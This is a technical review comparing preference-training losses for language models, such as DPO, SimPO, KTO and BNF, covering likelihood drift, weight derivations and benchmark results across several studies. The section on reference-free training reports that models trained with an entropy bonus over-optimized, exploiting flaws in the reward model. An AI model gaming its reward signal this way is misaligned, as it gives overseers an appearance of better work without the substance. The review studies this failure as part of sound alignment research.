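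Mao and colleagues measured drift on answers that their trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct models wrote to 1,000 questions from Wild-Bench, a test based on difficult requests from real users. They did not report how the likelihoods of the training pairs changed. The difference in log-likelihood between the policy and the reference model was smallest for BNF and largest for SimPO, with DPO and IPO in between. But BNF changed the logits more than DPO or IPO did. Mao and colleagues suggest that BNF raises many logits at a position together, and the softmax cancels the shared increase.

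### Removing one answer from each pair

To test BNF without pairs, Mao and colleagues randomly removed either the preferred or the rejected answer from some of the pairs used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the results. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 user prompts on which a judge compares the model's answers with those of an early GPT-4. The MATH scores cover only that benchmark's hardest level, and CRUX tests reasoning about code.

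| Prompts with both answers | Answers left | Wild-Bench score | Arena-Hard win rate | GSM8K | MATH | CRUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 29.2 | 36.1% | 78.5% | 6.8% | 38.1% |
| 0% | 50% | 36.0 | 48.4% | 80.1% | 9.4% | 35.6% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 36.2 | 49.7% | 77.9% | 9.3% | 36.7% |
| 50% | 75% | 36.7 | 51.4% | 76.4% | 10.0% | 37.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 37.5 | 52.1% | 77.0% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

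Without any pairs, BNF kept about four-fifths of its improvement on Wild-Bench and three-quarters on Arena-Hard. The chat scores rose steadily with the share of pairs, but the reasoning scores had no consistent trend. GSM8K was highest without pairs, which Mao and colleagues attribute to less over-fitting to the preference data, while CRUX was highest with 50% pairs.

Removing answers also shrinks the training set, by half in the 0% run, so some of the difference may come from less training rather than from missing partners. A separate learning-rate test supports this. With all pairs present, lowering the rate from $6\times10^{-7}$ to $4\times10^{-7}$ cut the Arena-Hard win rate from 52.1% to 49.3% and raised GSM8K from 77.0% to 78.4%, much like removing pairs. A fair comparison would keep the number of answers fixed. The learning-rate test also qualifies the claim that BNF has no extra setting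 to tune, since without a $\beta$ the learning rate has to control how far the policy moves.

Pairs may still help because they can protect wording that both answers share. If the preferred and rejected answers have equal length and begin with the same words, their BNF gradients for those words cancel exactly, because the factor depends only on the token and what comes before it. Without a preferred answer to cancel the gradient, BNF lowers the likelihood of a good opening along with that of the mistake that follows it.

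Mao and colleagues list two main limits of their study. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and are unsure whether the method would remain stable at 30 billion or more. They also simulated the unpaired data from ordinary pairs, so it may not resemble real ratings. They add that BNF could be combined with a pairwise constraint.

### KTO

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) is an older loss for single answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ again standing for the changes in log-likelihood since the start of training, the losses for a preferred and a rejected answer are

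$$\lambda_w\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_w - \kappa)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_l\,\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_l - \kappa)\big),$$

and the weights on their score vectors are

$$d_w = \lambda_w\beta\,\sigma'\big(\beta(\Delta_w-\kappa)\big), \qquad d_l = \lambda_l\beta\,\sigma'\big(\beta(\Delta_l-\kappa)\big), \qquad \sigma'(t) = \sigma(t)\,\sigma(-t).$$

$\sigma'$ is a bell curve with a peak of 0.25 at zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer 30 nats from $\kappa$ in either direction gets 18% of the maximum push, and one 50 nats away gets less than 3%. Like BNF, KTO pushes hardest near the reference point and has little effect on answers that have moved far from it, including preferred answers that have lost a lot of probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because an answer that is hard to learn may have the wrong label, but they warn that the model could also fail to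 learn from examples that are hard but correct.

The reference point $\kappa$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. To save computation, KTO matches each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt, averages the changes in log-likelihood, and replaces a negative average with zero. No gradient passes through $\kappa$, so it only moves the centre of the bell curve. KTO therefore uses other examples in the batch but does not need a second answer to the same prompt.

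Ethayarajh and colleagues tested changes to the loss by training an SFT version of Mistral-7B for one pass through UltraFeedback.

| Loss | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 46.3 | 39.0 |
| DPO | 44.1 | 40.0 |
| KTO | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| KTO without $\kappa$ | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| KTO with a log-sigmoid | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| KTO with a linear function | 6.1 | 42.0 |

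The linear version applies the unconstrained loss to single answers, and its score on BBH's reasoning tasks collapsed. The log-sigmoid version limits the downward push, but it pushes hardest on preferred answers that have lost the most probability. It scored about as badly as DPO. At least for this dataset, the shape of the constraint mattered more than whether the training data contained pairs.

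Using one answer per prompt halved the data and lowered KTO's scores by about 3 points on each test, but KTO stayed well ahead of DPO. In a separate experiment, on Llama-7B, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the preferred answers and raised $\lambda_w$ to compensate, and KTO still did better than DPO. They also used OpenAssistant, a dataset in which the answers to a prompt do not depend on one another. With one answer per prompt and 72% less data, KTO beat the SFT target answers in 63% of comparisons, against 60% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

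KTO does not prevent the likelihoods of preferred and rejected answers from falling together. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that both fall if the learning rate is too high.

### The density-ratio losses

*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) treats preference training as imitation of the unknown distribution that the preferred answers come from. Its method, direct imitation learning (DIL), uses the policy itself to fit a density ratio, which is the probability of an answer under one distribution divided by its probability under another. DIL has three versions, BCE, UKL and LSIF, named after the statistical methods they use. Direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO) is a related loss.

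Chen and colleagues derived the weights for all four losses. Each weight depends on only one answer's change from the reference model. The last three columns show how the weights respond to a change of 3 nats.

| Loss | $d_w$ | $d_l$ | Both at the start | $d_w$, preferred up 3 | $d_w$, preferred down 3 | $d_l$, rejected down 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIL-BCE | $\sigma(-\Delta_w)$ | $\sigma(\Delta_l)$ | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
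| DIL-UKL | $1$ | $e^{\Delta_l}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| DIL-LSIF | $e^{\Delta_w}$ | $e^{2\Delta_l}$ | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| DDRO | $1$ | $e^{\Delta_l}/(2-e^{\Delta_l})$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |

All four losses push the rejected answer down less as its likelihood falls. They differ more in how they treat the preferred answer. DIL-BCE pushes it up harder when it has lost likelihood and less once it has gained some. DIL-UKL and DDRO push it up with constant strength, as an SFT term would. DIL-LSIF pushes it up harder as its likelihood rises.

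Separate weights also restore a penalty that DPO lacks, on both likelihoods rising or falling together. If both answers' log-likelihoods fall 10 nats from their starting values, DPO's loss does not change, but DIL-BCE's rises from 1.4 to 10.

### Do separate weights prevent a joint fall?

At the start of training, $d_w$ and $d_l$ are equal in all of these losses (and in KTO if $\lambda_w = \lambda_l$), so their ratio is 1, as in DPO. The example pair used for the reweighted losses needs a ratio between 1.2 and 1.875, so both of its answers initially become less likely under all of them.

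With DIL-BCE, the ratio reaches 1.2 once the rejected answer's log-likelihood has fallen by about 0.3 nats, and the preferred answer's log-likelihood then starts to recover. With KTO at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0$, the ratio reaches 1.2 after the rejected answer's log-likelihood has fallen by about 9 nats and the preferred answer's by about 1. Under DPO, the preferred answer's log-likelihood would keep falling.

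If the score vectors stay fixed, DIL-BCE also keeps a single pair's ratio inside the band once it has entered. At the lower edge, the preferred answer's likelihood is steady and the rejected one's is falling, so $d_l$ shrinks and the ratio rises. At the upper edge, the rejected answer's likelihood is steady and the preferred one's is rising, so $d_w$ shrinks and the ratio falls. This matches Chen and colleagues' measurements on Mistral-7B, where DIL-BCE's ratio stayed near the middle of the band and the rejected likelihood fell without lowering the preferred one much.

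DDRO has no such correction at the upper edge, because its $d_w$ is always 1. In the example pair, the rejected answer would lose only about 0.36 nats before the upward push on the preferred answer stopped it from falling further. The preferred answer would then keep rising.

DDRO also has a hard limit on how much it can raise an answer's probability. Its derivation in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) assumes that the reference model's answers are a mixture of good and bad ones. If half are good and the policy $\pi$ has learned to produce only those, the bad answers must follow the distribution $2\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - \pi$. DDRO raises the likelihood of the preferred answers under $\pi$ and of the rejected answers under this second distribution. But $2\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - \pi$ is negative for any answer whose probability has more than doubled from the reference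 model's, so the loss, which takes the logarithm of this quantity, is undefined there.

A rejected answer reaches that limit after gaining 0.69 nats, which is only 0.0035 nats per token over 200 tokens. Updates to preferred answers could easily cause such a rise. The weight $d_l$ is already about 10 at a gain of 0.6 nats, and it grows without bound from there. Higuchi and Suzuki did see sudden spikes in the gradient, and they dealt with them by passing each answer's loss through a log-sigmoid. In the simplified form, this changes the weights to

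$$d_w = \frac{e^{\Delta_w}}{2+e^{\Delta_w}}, \qquad d_l = \frac{e^{\Delta_l}}{4-e^{\Delta_l}}.$$

Now $d_l$ is only 1 at the limit. But $d_w$ falls from 0.33 to 0.02 if the preferred answer's log-likelihood drops by 3 nats, so the loss no longer pushes it back up.

With this change, Higuchi and Suzuki trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and LLaMA-7B. With unpaired data, DDRO matched or beat KTO on four of five benchmarks. When they split DPO's pairs into single answers to train DDRO, it did about as well as DPO or slightly better. They prove that DDRO converges to the distribution of preferred answers as the data grows, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. But the proof relies on the mixture assumption, and the UltraFeedback answers they trained on did not come from their reference models.

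Chen and colleagues had less success with DDRO. In their Pythia-2.8B run, DDRO's ratio left the band, and training did not reach the state in which only the rejected answer becomes less likely. DDRO also failed in their uncalibrated Mistral-7B run, but it worked normally on Qwen2.5-7B, averaging 45.3 against DPO's 44.8. They list DDRO's loss without the log-sigmoid. If they trained that version, a rejected answer that crossed the limit could have produced invalid numbers, which would fit the Mistral failure.

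*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) also reports that DDRO's ratio often diverges. It proposes comparing the preferred answers with a mixture of preferred and rejected ones. If half the mixture is preferred, this ratio cannot exceed 2, because the mixture gives every answer at least half the probability that the preferred distribution does. This bound should remove the spikes, but it does not by itself keep the two weights inside the band.

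## Which losses do best in measured comparisons?

No loss comes first in every published comparison. SimPO's results vary the most. It scored highest on the chat benchmarks in its own paper, lowered Llama-3's score on school mathematics by more than a quarter in a second study, and ranked last of 20 variants in a third. The studies differ in their starting models, tasks and settings, and few of them tracked how the likelihoods of the training pairs changed.

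### SimPO's original results

In 2024, Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other preference losses in four settings. Two settings began with the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which the team put through SFT and then trained on UltraFeedback's existing answers. The other two began with the released instruction-tuned models. For these, the team sampled five new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst.

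The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by accuracy on GSM8K for the two Mistral settings. RRHF is an older ranking loss that combines a hinge on the per-token gap with an SFT term.

| Loss | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama-3 base | Llama-3 instruct | GSM8K, Mistral base | GSM8K, Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% | 28.1% | 40.5% |
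| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% | 12.1% | 31.3% | 4.8% | 37.8% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% | 33.7% | 39.7% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% | 21.8% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% | 27.1% | 39.4% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 28.9% | 33.1% | 38.7% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% | 38.5% | 38.8% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% | 42.2% | 36.9% |
| R-DPO | 17.4% | 27.3% | 17.6% | 41.1% | 18.1% | 37.0% |
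| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% | 22.2% | 35.3% |

SimPO beat the next-best loss by 3.6 to 4.8 points in every setting. Of the older variants, only R-DPO beat DPO in any setting. SimPO's lead was less consistent on Arena-Hard, where CPO scored 22.6% with Mistral instruct and SimPO scored 21.0%. CPO's answers were about 50% longer on average, and the benchmark's score did not correct for length. The SimPO model built on Gemma-2-9B also rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers.

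Meng and colleagues tuned every loss, including its learning rate, but their search ranges contained 12 combinations of hyperparameters for DPO and 48 for SimPO. If the team tried them all, SimPO had more chances of a lucky result, although luck alone would be unlikely to produce a lead of this size in all four settings.

With the Mistral base model, the three losses with the best chat scores (SimPO, R-DPO and DPO) lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6 to 10 points. SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO, which have an anchor term, raised it, and so did KTO. Meng and colleagues credit ORPO's SFT term with protecting its mathematical ability. Such a term did not always prevent a drop, though. RRHF also has one, and its accuracy fell from 28.1% to 4.8%. ORPO itself lost 3.6 points with the Mistral instruct model.

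### Seven losses on chat and reasoning

Mao and colleagues compared six of these losses with their own, BNF, which weakens the push on each token as its probability moves away from the reference model's. For the six older losses, they used models that Meng's team had already tuned and released. They trained BNF on the same data after searching over its learning rate and batch size. They report one score per model, with no repeated training runs.

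The first table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The Arena-Hard win rates are adjusted for length. MATH again covers only the hardest level, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected set of exam questions. The last column averages the four reasoning tests.

| Loss | Wild-Bench score | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MATH | CRUX | MMLU-Redux | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 33.9% | 78.5% | 6.8% | 38.1% | 62.4% | 46.5% |
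| SLiC-HF | 33.2 | 49.1% | 66.6% | 8.3% | 33.9% | 61.4% | 42.6% |
| DPO | 39.5 | 60.4% | 70.5% | 8.5% | 31.8% | 56.4% | 41.8% |
| IPO | 36.1 | 50.1% | 79.9% | 9.2% | 39.2% | 59.8% | 47.0% |
| KTO | 34.7 | 45.4% | 78.8% | 10.0% | 38.9% | 63.7% | 47.9% |
| CPO | 34.1 | 44.6% | 79.2% | 9.3% | 38.7% | 63.5% | 47.7% |
| SimPO | 37.2 | 52.2% | 56.6% | 6.0% | 32.6% | 55.0% | 37.6% |
| BNF | 37.5 | 54.8% | 77.0% | 9.3% | 35.4% | 61.4% | 45.8% |

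DPO gained the most on Arena-Hard but lost 8 points on GSM8K, and SimPO lost 22. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, not counting variation between training runs. The drops under DPO, SimPO and SLiC-HF are therefore far too large to be sampling noise, but IPO's rise from 78.5% to 79.9% could easily be noise.

With Llama-3 instruct, SimPO scored slightly higher than DPO on Arena-Hard in Meng and colleagues' study (33.8% against 32.6%), but DPO scored higher in Mao and colleagues' later study. The later study used Llama-3 training pairs chosen by a stronger reward model and, to save money, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo. Either change could have reversed the order.

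The other two models gave different patterns. Meng's team had released only DPO and SimPO versions of Gemma-2-9B.

| Loss | Mistral: Arena-Hard | Mistral: GSM8K | Mistral: reasoning average | Gemma-2: Arena-Hard | Gemma-2: GSM8K | Gemma-2: reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 42.7% | 31.2% | 54.9% | 87.9% | 56.3% |
| SLiC-HF | 28.9% | 43.6% | 30.7% | | | |
| DPO | 29.8% | 42.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% | 88.5% | 56.5% |
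| IPO | 25.4% | 35.8% | 29.6% | | | |
| KTO | 27.8% | 42.6% | 30.4% | | | |
| CPO | 28.1% | 42.3% | 30.6% | | | |
| SimPO | 36.0% | 33.7% | 27.4% | 72.6% | 87.7% | 55.0% |
| BNF | 35.2% | 39.7% | 30.4% | 77.5% | 88.0% | 57.0% |

IPO had the best GSM8K score on Llama-3 but lowered Mistral's by 7 points. DPO scored lower on Llama-3 but left Mistral's score almost unchanged. Gemma-2 gained 18 to 23 points on Arena-Hard with little or no loss of reasoning; the largest drops were 1.7 points on MATH and 3.2 on CRUX, both with SimPO. A trade-off between chat and reasoning is therefore common but avoidable, and the starting model seems to matter about as much as the loss.

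Mao and colleagues conclude that BNF best balances the two because it has the best average rank on all three models. Wild-Bench and Arena-Hard each supply two of the ranking's eight columns, so chat gets half the weight. If each benchmark counts once, KTO has the best average rank on Llama-3 (3.1), followed by IPO (3.3) and BNF (3.4), while BNF stays first on Mistral. BNF performs strongly overall, but how it compares with KTO depends on how much a developer values chat.

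They also stress that Gemma-2-9B with BNF outranks the far larger Nemotron-4-340B on Wild-Bench. The lead is two Elo points (1186 to 1184), which corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.3%.

### What the likelihood shifts measure

Mao and colleagues measured shifts in log-likelihood for four losses (BNF, DPO, IPO and SimPO). BNF had the smallest shift and SimPO the largest. The models wrote the test answers by always choosing the most likely next token, so the average shift only roughly corresponds to the KL divergence, which requires random samples. It shows how unlikely these answers were under the reference model.

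This measure doesn't cover the training pairs, so a loss could show a small shift and still cause severe displacement. Suppose training lowers the log-likelihood of a preferred answer in the data from −120 to −180 nats, while the log-likelihood of the policy's own top answer to a test question rises from −60 to −40. The measured shift is 20 nats, which leaves out the 60-nat fall. Each model also wrote its own answers, so the four losses are compared on different text. Differences in length don't explain BNF's result, because its shift was also the smallest per token.

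Mao and colleagues suggest that a model keeps its reasoning ability better when training shifts its token log-likelihoods only a little, and that large shifts may explain why SimPO's reasoning got worse. They sorted tokens into ten equal groups by how far DPO had shifted their log-likelihoods, then placed the other models' tokens in the same groups. BNF had more tokens in the middle groups and SimPO had more at the extremes, which fits this idea. IPO and DPO don't fit it well, because their distributions were similar but IPO scored 79.9% on GSM8K and DPO only 70.5%. Shifts on chat questions may also be a poor guide to mathematics, and the study didn't measure them for KTO or CPO, which had the best reasoning averages on Llama-3.

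### Twenty variants with five seeds

Comparing single training runs can't separate the effect of a loss from luck. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with each of 20 preference losses, using five random seeds per loss. (A different Li's team studied collapse in *ECHO*.) The training pairs came from the model's self-play on GSM8K's training problems, and GSM8K was also the test benchmark. All runs used the same code, optimizer and learning rate.

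The table lists the losses most relevant to likelihood drift. The $p$-values are from comparisons with DPO and are not corrected for the number of tests.

| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
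| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.4% | 1.6 | +1.7 | 0.22 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| β-DPO | 45.8% | 4.3 | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if all the losses were equally good. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it did worse. Li concludes that changes to the loss have a negligible effect and that developers can safely use plain DPO.

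The results rule out very large improvements on DPO for this task, but the experiment was too small to detect most gains of 2 to 4 points. With five runs each, two losses whose scores vary as much as DPO's would have to differ by about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. Li's claim that the design can detect differences of 1 point is therefore far too optimistic.

The order of the means is also roughly what one would expect if limiting drift helped. Each of the six best losses either separately raises the preferred answer's likelihood (ORPO, DPO-Positive and CPO) or pulls the likelihoods or their margin towards a finite target (SPPO, IPO and Cal-DPO). The first group's results have a simpler possible explanation, however. The training data consisted of GSM8K solutions, so a loss that raises their likelihood teaches the test task directly. Plain SFT on correct solutions reached 54.4%,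 about the same as ORPO.

A seeding bug adds further uncertainty. After the main runs, Li found that the program never passed the seed to the component that orders the training data, so runs with different seeds used the same order. Twelve of the 20 losses ended with identical loss values on all five seeds. Identical runs should give identical answers when the model always picks the most likely token, yet every loss has a spread of at least 0.6 points in the results, which Li doesn't explain.

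Li then retrained five methods with three working seeds each. Average accuracy was 54.4% for SFT, 52.2% for IPO, 51.2% for KTO, 49.1% for DPO and 38.7% for SimPO. Every IPO run beat every DPO run by at least 2.4 points. Three runs per method are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results hardly support Li's estimate that the choice of loss changes accuracy by only about 1 point.

### How Li set each loss

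Li did not tune the losses separately. Every run used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and Li meant to use each method's published defaults for the other settings. But for SimPO, Li lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5.

The study's only significant result is for SimPO with $\beta = 0.1$, a setting that hardly limits separation. The sigmoid $\sigma(\gamma - u)$ starts at 0.62 for a pair with no per-token gap. At a gap of 1 nat per token, or 200 nats for two 200-token answers, it has fallen only to 0.60, whereas with $\beta = 2$ it would have fallen to 0.18. *ECHO* measures a loss's demand as the gap at which its push has nearly vanished. That gap is 55 nats per token for this version of SimPO, compared with 42 for the ranking loss that collapsed in *ECHO*.

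SimPO's $\beta$ setting may be only part of the reason for its poor score. AlphaPO, which also divides by length and has no anchor term, came second to last, so length normalization without an anchor may have hurt performance on this task. Rerunning SimPO at $\beta = 2$ would help separate the two explanations.

The runs were also short, since the listed settings imply about 150 updates. At the start of training, DPO and most losses that measure change from the reference model push the model in the same direction, so the constraint functions would have had similar effects if the margins stayed small. Li reports training losses but not the log-likelihoods of the answers, so this remains a guess.

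### Results at other model sizes

Li repeated a smaller version of the comparison on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, training all parameters in the models up to 3 billion but only LoRA adapters in the 7B runs. The table gives GSM8K accuracy under strict scoring, which requires the answer in the expected format, and flexible scoring, which accepts other formats.

| Method | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
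|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO ranked last in the smaller models but first at 7B. Li calls this a complete reversal caused by scale, but SimPO's lead depends on how the answers are scored. Under flexible scoring at 7B, it drops to fourth, behind DPO, IPO and KTO, so at least part of its lead comes from writing answers in the right format.

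Format matters even more at 3B. The untrained model scored 10.7% under strict scoring but 62.9% under flexible scoring, which accepts a correct answer in any format. In the original runs, training raised the strict scores for SFT and DPO but lowered the flexible score to 44.3% with SFT, 42.9% with DPO and 40.6% with SimPO.

To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li also trained the 3B model with adapters and found almost no difference from full-parameter training. Two of the three adapter scores, 18.04% for SFT and 6.90% for SimPO, exactly match those from the original full-parameter runs. That would be a surprising coincidence, and it could mean the adapters were not in use. The study has no full-parameter runs at 7B, so it doesn't show whether scale or LoRA changed the order.

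General ability barely changed, as measured by three multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. The average score stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's for every 1.5B model and within 0.6 for every 7B model. But on these tests, the option with the highest likelihood counts as the model's answer. Like a preference loss, the tests compare answers with one another, so a drop in likelihood shared by all the options would not change the score.

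### Reference-free training on fresh samples

SimPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, examined what happens when a model trains without a reference model on answers it has just written. They begin by deriving SimPO from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] + \alpha H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

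The same steps as in DPO's derivation, but without the reference model, then give

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(\alpha(z_w - z_l)\big).$$

Dividing by length and subtracting $\gamma$ gives SimPO. Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that neither step follows from the derivation and treat both as practical additions. The result fits the earlier observation that SimPO amounts to DPO with a uniform reference model, because the KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy.

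They then trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using a separate reward model to score new samples throughout training. Some runs used the usual KL penalty, and the others used an entropy bonus divided by length. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, training with the KL penalty remained stable, but every model with the entropy bonus soon over-optimized, exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of writing better summaries.

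A learning rate of $10^{-7}$ stabilized the 1B and 6.9B models, but the 1B model did equally well with no entropy bonus. The 2.8B model over-optimized with every bonus tested, even at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-8}$. Each setting was run only once, so the 2.8B model's different behaviour could be due to chance.

The cause they propose is plausible. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus grows as sampled answers become less likely, so it doesn't pull the policy back. When they reversed the bonus to reward low entropy, the 1B model stayed stable at $10^{-6}$, but the 2.8B model still failed.

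These runs did not use SimPO's pairwise loss, so they don't show how SimPO would behave on fresh pairs. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that fixed data and the constant $\gamma$ protect it in ordinary use. In a DPO run, they found that the reference model's gap between preferred and rejected answers, averaged over each batch, stayed in a narrow range, much like a constant. But if single pairs vary by 40 nats, the average over 64 of them varies by only 5, so the narrow range could hide large differences between pairs. SimPO can also collapse on fixed data, as it did in *ECHO* after long training from a base model.

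### Why the rankings differ

| Study | Starting models | Training task | Learning rate | Repeated runs | Likelihoods reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | general chat | tuned for each loss, $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | none reported | held-out preferred answers, for DPO and SimPO |
| Mao and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | general chat | $5\times10^{-7}$ to $8\times10^{-7}$ for BNF, as released for the rest | none reported | each model's own answers, for four losses |
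| Li | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | school mathematics | $10^{-6}$ for all | up to five | none |
| Çağatan and Akgün | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | summaries, fresh samples | $5\times10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$ | none | KL divergence from the reference model |

In Li's study, GSM8K measures how much a loss improves the models at the task they trained on. Mao's models trained on general chat, so their GSM8K scores show how much math ability they kept. A high score in one study therefore doesn't predict a high score in the other.

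Tuning can also favour one ability over another. BNF's learning-rate test suggested that a team that picks its settings by chat scores will tend to choose higher learning rates, which hurt reasoning. For Llama-3 instruct, Meng and colleagues chose $10^{-6}$ for SimPO, the highest rate in their search. Some of SimPO's drop on GSM8K may come from that learning rate rather than from its loss function.

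Even the test prompt affects the results. The two chat studies appear to have tested the same IPO version of Mistral instruct on GSM8K. Meng and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt and found that the model scored 1 point below the starting model, while Mao and colleagues gave no examples and found that it scored 7 points below.

### Using the preferred answer's reward to pick a checkpoint

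These comparisons can't show whether displacement causes the drops in ability, because none reports both the preferred answers' likelihoods and the test scores for every loss. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) comes closer, although it covers only DPO. Tang trained Qwen3.5-9B to act as a customer-service agent that uses software tools to look up records and make changes.

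Tang compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found the point where they diverged. The successful attempt's action at that point became the preferred answer, and the failed attempt's action became the rejected one. Tang trained the model on the resulting 161 pairs in 16 DPO configurations.

The most useful sign of a good checkpoint was the preferred answer's implicit reward, $\beta(z_w - z_w^{\mathrm{ref}})$. The agent improved in configurations where this reward stayed positive and lost existing skills where it turned negative. The configurations that lost skills had larger margins, so a developer who chose the checkpoint with the widest margin would have picked one of them.

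The best configuration raised the average reward only slightly, from 0.338 to 0.355, on the 375 tasks of tau2-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. Airlines and retail accounted for most of the gain, and in those two areas 40 tasks improved and 25 got worse. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The training pairs came from the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show that the agent would do better on new tasks.

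A negative reward may matter less in general chat, where probability can move to another good wording. This may be why raising SimPO's $\gamma$ at first improved chat scores even as the preferred answers became less likely. A tool call often has only one correct form, so if training makes that form less likely, the agent has fewer good alternatives.
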